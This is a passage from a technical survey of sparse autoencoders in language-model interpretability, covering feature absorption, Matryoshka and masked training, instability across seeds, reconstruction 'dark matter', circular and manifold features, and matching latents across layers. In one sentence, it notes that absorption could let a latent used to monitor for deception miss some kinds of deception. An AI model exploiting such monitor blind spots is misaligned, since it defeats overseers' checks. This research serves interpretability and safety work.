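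Chanin and colleagues then found that the specific latent, 1085, had absorbed the general feature, taking over its information about the letter. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. Switching it off after removing the S component from its direction had no significant effect.

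The number of active latents explains why training favors this. Let the orthogonal unit vectors $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ be the directions for "starts with S" and the word "short". The token "short" contributes $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$.

| | General latent adds | "Short" latent adds | Active on "short" | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | $\mathbf{s}$ | $\mathbf{w}$ | Both | $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$ |
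| With absorption | $\mathbf{s}$ | $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$ | "Short" latent only | $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$ |

The reconstruction is perfect either way, but absorption uses one fewer active latent. An L1 penalty also favors absorption: if decoder directions have length one, the two separate latents' activations sum to 2, while the absorbing latent's activation is only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees a slot for another latent.

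Absorption works here because "short" always starts with S. If the specific feature sometimes occurred without the general one, the absorbing latent would add the general feature where it was absent. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four made-up features and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rare features occurred only alongside the common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature, which cut the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 per input. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

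*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity didn't eliminate it. In very sparse SAEs, the latents for a word's first letter were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while in denser ones they caught more words but were wrong more often. None detected first letters as well as a linear probe. Absorption would be a serious problem for someone monitoring a latent for deception, because the examples that activate the latent would not show the kinds of deception it misses.

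### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent absorption by making the general latents useful on their own. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bart Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries of increasing size inside one another, like Russian dolls. Each dictionary of size $m$ has to reconstruct the activation vector from the first $m$ latents alone. In notation close to that of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the reconstructions and the combined error are

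$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2$$

where the second sum runs over the chosen sizes. Researchers can fix these sizes in advance or draw new ones for each batch.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent belongs to a small inner dictionary and the "short" latent only to the full one. Without absorption, the inner dictionary reconstructs $\mathbf{s}$ but misses $\mathbf{w}$, for a squared error of 1. With absorption, it reconstructs nothing on "short", for a squared error of 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the input exactly in both cases. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction loss. This penalty does not apply to two latents that always appear in the same dictionaries, so absorption can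 still occur between them.

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs tend to score best or nearly best on sparse probing and on tests that remove a chosen concept, and their results hold steady or improve as the dictionary grows. However, *SAEBench* found that their reconstruction is slightly worse. Their nested structure also does not guarantee that the same features will recur in another training run or at another sparsity level.

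### Masked regularization

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the training text instead of the dictionary. They replace 30% of a passage's tokens with "..." before the language model processes it, then train the SAE on the resulting activation vectors with the usual loss. This is meant to break up words that often occur together, so that merging their features lowers the SAE's loss by less.

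They added masking to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents and scored absorption on a scale where higher is better:

| Model and training | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka only | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia-160M, with masking | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka only | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, with masking | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

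Masking reduced absorption most in the sparsest SAEs, where it was worst, but slightly increased it in the two densest Gemma SAEs. Reconstruction got slightly worse. At an L0 of 20, explained variance fell from 72.2% to 71.3% on Pythia and from 53.5% to 53.1% on Gemma. Masking half of the tokens on Pythia raised the absorption score to 89.6 but lowered explained variance to 69.5%. Probes on the latents also did a little better on unfamiliar data, though still worse than probes on the raw activations.

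These gains have no error bars, and differences of two or three points could partly reflect random variation between training runs. The explanation is also incomplete. Masking can separate words that only tend to occur together, but it can't separate the word "short" from the property of starting with S, which it always has.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

Even with the same width, sparsity and data, training with a new seed gives a different dictionary. Latents have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their latents first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared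 if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

Two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the MLP at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

The overlap shrank with wider dictionaries and with more active latents per token, and grew with longer training. It was higher among SAEs with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 reported that over 90% of latents recur.

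Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret, so they are not all noise. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activations with a score of 0.87, yet the latent matched to it in the other run had almost nothing in common with it. An SAE's lack of a latent for some concept is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept, since an SAE trained with another seed might have found it.

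Dictionaries may differ between runs because they are arbitrary, with latents that are accidents of training and happen to add up to a good reconstruction. Alternatively, each dictionary may be one of several valid bases. A basis is a set of directions that can be combined to build every vector in a space, and the same space has many of them. In that case, each run describes the same structure in the layer but divides it up differently.

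The features are unlikely to be completely arbitrary, because 42% of the Pythia latents reached a cosine similarity of 0.7 in both comparisons, which unrelated directions practically never do. Leask and colleagues' stitching results also fit the idea of several bases. Exchanging groups of related latents between SAEs of different widths improved reconstruction on average, which would be surprising if the dictionaries were unrelated.

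### Which latents recur

A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a latent that nearly always recurs from one that got lucky. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they estimated the probability that it reappears:

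$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at cosine} \geq 0.7}{95}$$

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average probability was 0.75, well above the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to agree and studied a narrower dictionary on the residual stream.

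The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.7% |

The most stable type of SAE reconstructs activations worst, and stable features aren't necessarily correct. JumpReLU was more stable than TopK here, but TopK recovered far more of the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' test. Absorption could also be perfectly stable, since it lowers the loss in every run.

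Gerasimov and colleagues then measured how much the two groups contribute by setting a number of stable latents to zero and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the larger unstable group was more active overall. Yet removing the stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Each run thus seems to find most of what matters for predicting ordinary text, which counts against the arbitrary reading.

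The explanations of stable and unstable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Unstable latents mostly respond to fragments, such as words that begin with "Tro". In a small test, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone. Unstable latents may still be useful, because a latent that matters only in rare situations would hardly affect an average over ordinary text.

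SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had almost no stable latents, so stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones. Explanation scores often failed to make this distinction in Heap and colleagues' tests.

### How unstable latents can share a subspace

A set of latents can fail to recur even though the space they cover does. Suppose one run has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another run has three latents in the directions

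$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,2,\,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,-1,\,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,\,2,\,2)$$

These are also at right angles to one another and cover the same space. But the best match for any axis has a cosine similarity of 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of the six latents would count as recurring.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of the space covered by one run's unstable latents accounted for a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. The unstable latents also occupied fewer dimensions, effectively 59% to 65% of the layer's 768, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

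A synthetic test showed that the mechanism can work. It used 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar planes. All 100 features were real by construction, so a layer can have true features that SAEs recover inconsistently because their loss can't single them out.

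This is the best evidence for the interpretation that the dictionary is one of several valid bases. It is less clear-cut than the toy example, because 59% of 768 dimensions is about 450, and two subspaces that large must overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues say it doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

As a partial remedy, they pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, this dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. It scored slightly higher on interpretability and slightly lower on tests that remove a concept. The drawback is that the method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

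### More data and crowded neighbourhoods

Some disagreement between runs might come from stopping training too early, since reconstruction can look good long before the individual latents settle. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. But only 2% of its latents matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, rising to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

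Their looser measure, which requires only that the encoder and decoder point to the same partner, gave 67% even at 5 million tokens. This may overstate the agreement between runs. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs shared a starting point.

More data reduces seed dependence but doesn't eliminate it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs will converge on the same latents with enough data, but only if training reaches the best possible loss and only one dictionary achieves that loss. The last condition fails if several bases are equally good.

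Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to recognise stable latents without training a second SAE. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, they calculated six statistics from a single run. The most informative was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding distinguished stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.82, and all six statistics together reached 0.87. Firing frequency gave only 0.61.

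The stable latents were the ones in crowded regions, although Lim and colleagues had expected crowding to leave more freedom to choose different directions. Matched latents usually fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation near zero, so the matches were probably not accidental pairings with a neighbour of the true counterpart. The group suggests that crowded regions contain concepts important enough for every run to devote latents to them. The unstable latents can be isolated and still share a subspace, since a subspace with hundreds of dimensions has room for many isolated directions.

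Their sparsity results fit the view that a layer has several possible bases. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of the latents were stable across three seeds. With 256 active latents, only 3% were stable, partly because most of the latents in that SAE hardly ever fired. The layer has 512 dimensions, so an SAE that can use 256 latents at once probably has many good ways to reconstruct a vector, and the sparsity limit probably rules out few of them.

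### Whether a match has the same effect

Two latents can point in the same direction and still fire on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared the effects of matched latents from different seeds in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed each latent's contribution at one layer and measured the change in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from the first latent.

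The share of pairs that passed was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a narrower dictionary. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so the matches are real. But a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that a pair will pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7 failed.

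Li also compared what the two latents add at the edited layer itself, which takes much less time than running the rest of the model. The relative error there is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how similar their activations are across the image, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. With equal strengths and both similarities at 0.9, the error is 0.38, already above the limit of 0.25. This check, which Li added after seeing the main results, predicted the outcome wrongly for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the encoder and decoder directions was wrong for up to 86.

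One of Li's results counts against the view that each dictionary is a different basis for the same space. If two seeds only divided that space differently, a combination of latents from one SAE should reproduce a latent from the other that has no good match. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE, and at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of weakly matched pairs in each setting passed the test. The encoder may be part of the reason. Even if two sets of decoder directions cover the same space, their latents switch on at different thresholds, and a weighted sum can't undo that. The experiment covers only image models and SAEs trained on 4,000 images, so it doesn't rule out shared subspaces in language models. But it means that finding the same subspace in two runs is not enough to translate an edit from one dictionary into the other.

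## What a sparse linear dictionary cannot represent or recover

Different dictionaries for the same layer all leave a reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which is the part of the activation vector that no latent explains. As the results for Gemma-7B and Qwen3-1.7B showed, this can hurt a model's predictions more than the error's size suggests.

### Why small errors do large damage

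An SAE can explain most of the variance in a layer's activations and still harm the model's predictions, partly because later layers may depend on a direction along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose the activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and only the second affects the next-token prediction. An SAE that perfectly reconstructs the first direction but misses the second explains 99% of the variance and loses all the information that affects the prediction.

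According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE reconstructions raised a model's loss more than random changes to the activations of the same length as the SAE's error. The gap disappeared when Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee later compared the errors instead with steps in the direction of the difference between two real activation vectors.

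The random changes probably had too little effect to be a fair baseline. If later layers mainly use 200 of a layer's 4,000 dimensions, only about 5% of a random vector's squared length lies in those 200. The difference between two real activations lies in the directions where activations vary, and much of an SAE's error presumably does too.

### Dark matter

Researchers call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter". Wider dictionaries leave less of it, but Gao and colleagues found that a power law fit their reconstruction errors best with an added constant, which represents error that more latents would not remove. They speculated that activations contain something denser than sparse features, such as noise.

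Engels and colleagues investigated how much of the error is a simple function of the input. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activation vectors. On 150,000 of these they fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activation vector, and they tested it on the rest:

$$\mathbf{e} = \underbrace{B\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{e} - B\mathbf{x})}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

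A feature missing from the dictionary produces error that is linear in the SAE's input $\mathbf{x}$. If the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$ has length one and is orthogonal to the other features, its strength is $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and the SAE's error is $(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$, which a matrix applied to $\mathbf{x}$ can reproduce exactly. Error that appears only when some latent falls below its threshold is nonlinear, so a matrix can't reproduce it.

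The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted the squared length of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. The *Gemma Scope* reconstructions are about 10% too short, but the matrix was not just undoing this shrinkage. If it were, its output would point in the same direction as $\mathbf{x}$, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

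In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew at fixed L0, and all of the improvement came from the linear part of the error. In other layers the nonlinear error may have fallen somewhat, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. Larger and smaller SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens. If these trends continue, some error of both kinds will remain however wide the dictionary is.

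The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn. New SAEs trained separately on the two parts left about 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and about 59% for the nonlinear error. The latents for the linear error were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are modest and come from the errors of a single SAE. But the nonlinear error still harms the model's performance, since each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

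Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, the slower search method described earlier, cut the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE reconstructions of the preceding components, such as the attention output, predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

Later work has proposed causes for the missing structure but has not settled how much of it each one explains. One possibility is that some features are not single directions.

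### Days of the week as points on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because a model could store them as two separate numbers. Dog breeds are also reducible because a dog usually has only one breed. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position to at most two values.

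Suppose a layer places the seven days evenly around a circle, with day $k$ at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 6$$

Two ordinary coordinates describe every day. A latent, however, can only add a positive amount of its direction, so an SAE needs two latents per axis, one for each way along it. Four latents are enough to reconstruct all seven days exactly, but so are seven latents that each point at one day:

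| Dictionary | Latents | Average number active | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two per axis | 4 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| One per day | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The second dictionary is better under both an L0 and an L1 penalty, so a sufficiently wide SAE will tend to learn it. It describes each day perfectly, but no latent shows that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. That information is only in the angles between the decoder directions.

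Engels and colleagues found circles by grouping latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructing activations from one group at a time, and viewing the results in two dimensions. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in a circle in the right order. The researchers could not explain why they found so few interpretable examples.

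They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 such problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 solved only 8, even though it has the circle. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a plane in which the days form a circle. They moved the activation from one day's point to another's and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did.

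The circle from Mistral's SAE at layer 8 also worked. With it, the model's output favoured the new answer by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When the researchers reused both circles at layer 6, the output still favoured the new answer by 2.32 logits with the SAE's circle, while the directly fitted one had almost no effect. So the SAE had captured the right plane, although no single latent represented it.

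The experiment shows that later layers get the day from the plane, but not that the model adds days by moving around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues as evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute.

### What lies between two days

Points between the days on the circle may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's representation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

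Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but don't think they represent time. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases like "very rainy" did. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

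The space between days did not represent uncertainty either. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the representation moved inwards from one of the days instead of around the circle to a point between them. When the group moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. At layer 28 the same movement changed the output more smoothly, probably because that layer is close to the output.

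These results suggest that an SAE is better suited to weekdays than the circle first implies. It can represent the seven days with one latent each, and a lower activation could represent a less certain day. But weekdays are an easy case because there are only seven, and the group has not yet tested continuous concepts such as colour.

### How dictionaries cover curves

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied several such concepts, including colour, temperature and age, at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept lay on a manifold, a curved shape with few dimensions. Ideally, an SAE would capture a manifold with a small group of latents that all fire on every point and whose directions span the subspace it lies in. At the other extreme, an SAE would tile the manifold with latents that each cover a separate piece.

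They trained five types of SAE and analysed only those that explained over 85% of the variance. In all of these, reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than its space has dimensions, and the latents overlapped instead of tiling the manifold cleanly. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that indicated the decade. Reading the explanation of only one of these latents would not reveal that the model arranges years along a curve.

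Finding the latents that belong together is also harder than the weekday example suggests. For colours, days and temperature, similarity between decoder directions did not separate the three sets of latents. Statistics on which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. Using them, the researchers also found a manifold they had not been looking for, which concerns the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The comparison used only three latents per concept, and the researchers consider this kind of search unreliable.

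Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain why dictionaries differ between seeds, since there are many equally good ways to tile a curve. But a flat circle can't explain much of the instability reported above. If four or more latents are evenly spaced around the circle, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707. Two different tilings would therefore still match at the usual threshold of 0.7. The explanation would need manifolds with more dimensions.

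### Whether curves use up the dictionary

If the points fill a whole circle and only one latent fires at a time, four evenly spaced latents leave 18% of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%. Each extra latent still reduces the error a little, so an SAE might use latents for a common manifold instead of for rare features.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce the loss on a feature in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. An SAE with $N$ latents then minimises its total loss by discovering a number of features $D(N)$ that grows as

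$$D(N) \propto N \;\text{ if }\; \alpha < \beta, \qquad D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \;\text{ if }\; \beta < \alpha$$

The second case is the worrying one because, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, even though only the most common feature was a manifold.

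Those values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close to the group's rough estimates, but the estimate of $\beta$ comes from hollow spheres, on which every point has the same strength. When the strength varied, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. Real features probably vary in strength, as the weekday circle in GPT-2 does. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument against the worrying case, but they leave open which case applies to real SAEs.

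In the later results on Llama 3.1 8B, real SAEs spread manifolds over many more latents than the spaces containing them have dimensions, which makes the optimistic case less certain. The results don't show that this kept the SAEs from learning rare features. If it did, the missing features would add to the dark matter, mainly to its linear part. Tiling could add to the nonlinear part, because the error changes direction abruptly where one latent takes over from the next.

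### Structure over time

An SAE also ignores the order of the activation vectors in a text. Each vector depends on the preceding words, but the SAE encodes it separately, so rearranging the vectors would not change the SAE's loss.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and Sai Sumedh R., 2025) argues that SAEs assume that concepts at different positions are independent and that their statistics stay the same throughout a text. Language model activations violate both assumptions. They involve more conceptual dimensions as a text goes on, and correlations between concepts depend on the context. For example, the word "defendant" near the start of a story makes legal concepts more likely for many sentences afterwards.

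Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to SAEs, splits each activation into a part predictable from the preceding context and a remainder that contains new information. This could separate the ongoing topic of a trial from the surprise of a particular verdict. An SAE has to describe both with the same kind of latent. Still, a mistaken assumption doesn't make every latent wrong. The weekday latents, for example, can be accurate even though they ignore the circle.

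### When an SAE recovers the true features

Even if every feature were a single direction and time did not matter, an SAE might still get the features wrong. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse this case mathematically. Let the list $\mathbf{s}$ contain the true strengths of $n$ features, and let the columns of $D$ be their directions. The layer has fewer than $n$ dimensions. A simplified SAE, with no offsets or sparsity penalty, uses the same weights to encode and decode:

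$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{s}, \qquad \mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{T}\mathbf{f}$$

The SAE recovers the features if $\mathbf{f}$ equals $\mathbf{s}$, apart from the order of the entries and any extra zeros. The group proves that this happens at the lowest possible loss under three conditions:

- The SAE has at least as many latents as there are features.
- No two feature directions overlap positively, so $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j \le 0$ for every pair.
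- The features are extremely sparse, with the probability that any given feature is absent approaching 1.

The best weights are then $W = D^{T}$, and if there are exactly $n$ latents, they are the only solution apart from reordering. This is because, as with the opposite pairs in the toy model of superposition, almost every nonempty input contains just one feature, so the ReLU removes all the false readings.

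The condition on overlaps is very restrictive. In a space with $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ directions can avoid positive overlaps with one another, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions could have at most 8,192 features, far fewer than the superposition hypothesis allows. Related features may also overlap positively, as they did in Prieto and colleagues' network. A real SAE can use thresholds to remove small positive overlaps, but the simplified one has no thresholds.

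### Why a perfect reconstruction can be wrong

When several features occur together, the SAE can reconstruct the activation perfectly from the wrong strengths. In one of the group's examples, three features share two dimensions:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{s} = (0.5,\; 1.0,\; 0.8), \qquad \mathbf{x} = (0.5,\; 0.2)$$

With the optimal weights, the latents are $(0.5,\, 0.2,\, 0)$. The second feature's activation has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2, and the third's has fallen to 0. The decoder still reconstructs the input, $(0.5,\, 0.2)$, with zero error.

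This is possible because the two kinds of error measure different things. If $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{f}$ is the error in the strengths, then with the optimal weights

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 = \lVert D\boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2$$

In the example, $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (0,\, 0.8,\, 0.8)$. Its squared length is 1.28, but the two mistakes cancel when $D$ maps them into the layer. Whenever a layer has more features than dimensions, some combinations of mistakes cancel like this, and no reconstruction score can detect them. A sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the wrong answer uses two latents and the right one uses three.

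The decoder directions in the example are all correct, and only the activations are wrong. This helps explain why the result seems to conflict with Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, in which TopK SAEs found nearly all the directions when the features were equally common, even though about 20 were active at once. That test measured only whether the directions were correct, while Cui and colleagues also require correct activations. Cui and colleagues' proof covers only the simplified SAE, so it doesn't fully support their conclusion that full recovery is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity.

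### What reweighting changes

Cui and colleagues propose giving some dimensions of the activation vector more weight in the loss than others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \Gamma(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) \rVert^2, \qquad \Gamma = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots)$$

The loss gives small weights to dimensions that mix many features and large weights to dimensions that mainly represent one. This should bring the loss closer to the error in the feature strengths, because overlapping features contribute less to the loss. Since nobody knows the true feature directions in a real model, the method uses a dimension's variance as a rough sign that it represents a single feature. It isn't clear what this variance measures in the residual stream, where single coordinates have no meaning of their own.

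On artificial data with many features active at once, the reweighted SAEs estimated the features' true strengths better than ordinary SAEs did and reconstructed the activations about as well. On the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, the stronger of two weightings raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points (range 0.8 to 6.9). SAEs on untrained networks can get similar scores, so the gains are weak evidence that the reweighted SAEs found more of the model's own features. Reweighting also can't correct the example with three features, because the reconstruction error there is already zero in every dimension.

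## Following features from one layer to the next

An SAE describes the activation vector at one layer, but not how the model computed that vector or what later layers do with it. Following a feature through the model requires matching latents between SAEs trained on different layers. The latents' numbers don't help, because each SAE assigns them arbitrarily. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) traced a latent for the word "panic" through layers 0 to 5 of GPT-2 small. Its number was 21,891 in the first SAE, then 19,235, 20,272, 18,762, 17,895 and 21,017.

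Scale and sparsity differ between layers too. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, so the same activation value can be strong in one layer and weak in a later one. The canonical *Gemma Scope* SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have an L0 of 141 at layer 2 and 59 at layer 3. Even if both layers represented the same features, the layer 3 SAE would use fewer than half as many active latents on average.

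### Why features should persist

The architecture of a transformer gives a good reason to expect most features to survive from one layer to the next. Each layer adds its attention output $\mathbf{a}$ and MLP output $\mathbf{m}$ to the residual stream and leaves the rest as it was:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{x}^{(\ell-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{m}^{(\ell)}$$

If layer 3 adds a direction for "this text is French" to the residual stream, that direction is still present at layer 10 unless a layer in between cancels it. SAEs trained on the residual stream at the two layers should then have latents with similar decoder directions. This doesn't apply to SAEs trained on MLP or attention outputs, because those vectors contain only what a single layer adds.

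Even if features stayed the same from one layer to the next, the dictionaries would not match completely. SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds differ in many of their latents, so some of the mismatch between layers must come from training rather than from the model. Comparing each layer's SAE with a second one trained on the same layer with a different seed would show how much.

### The matching problem

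Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, proposed a method called SAE Match that needs only the weights of the two SAEs and no text. It assumes that two dictionaries of the same width contain roughly the same features in a different order. It then looks for the reordering, or permutation, $\pi$ that makes the paired weights as similar as possible. For the decoder directions of layers $A$ and $B$, the objective is

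$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \big\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{A} - \mathbf{d}_{\pi(i)}^{B} \big\rVert^2$$

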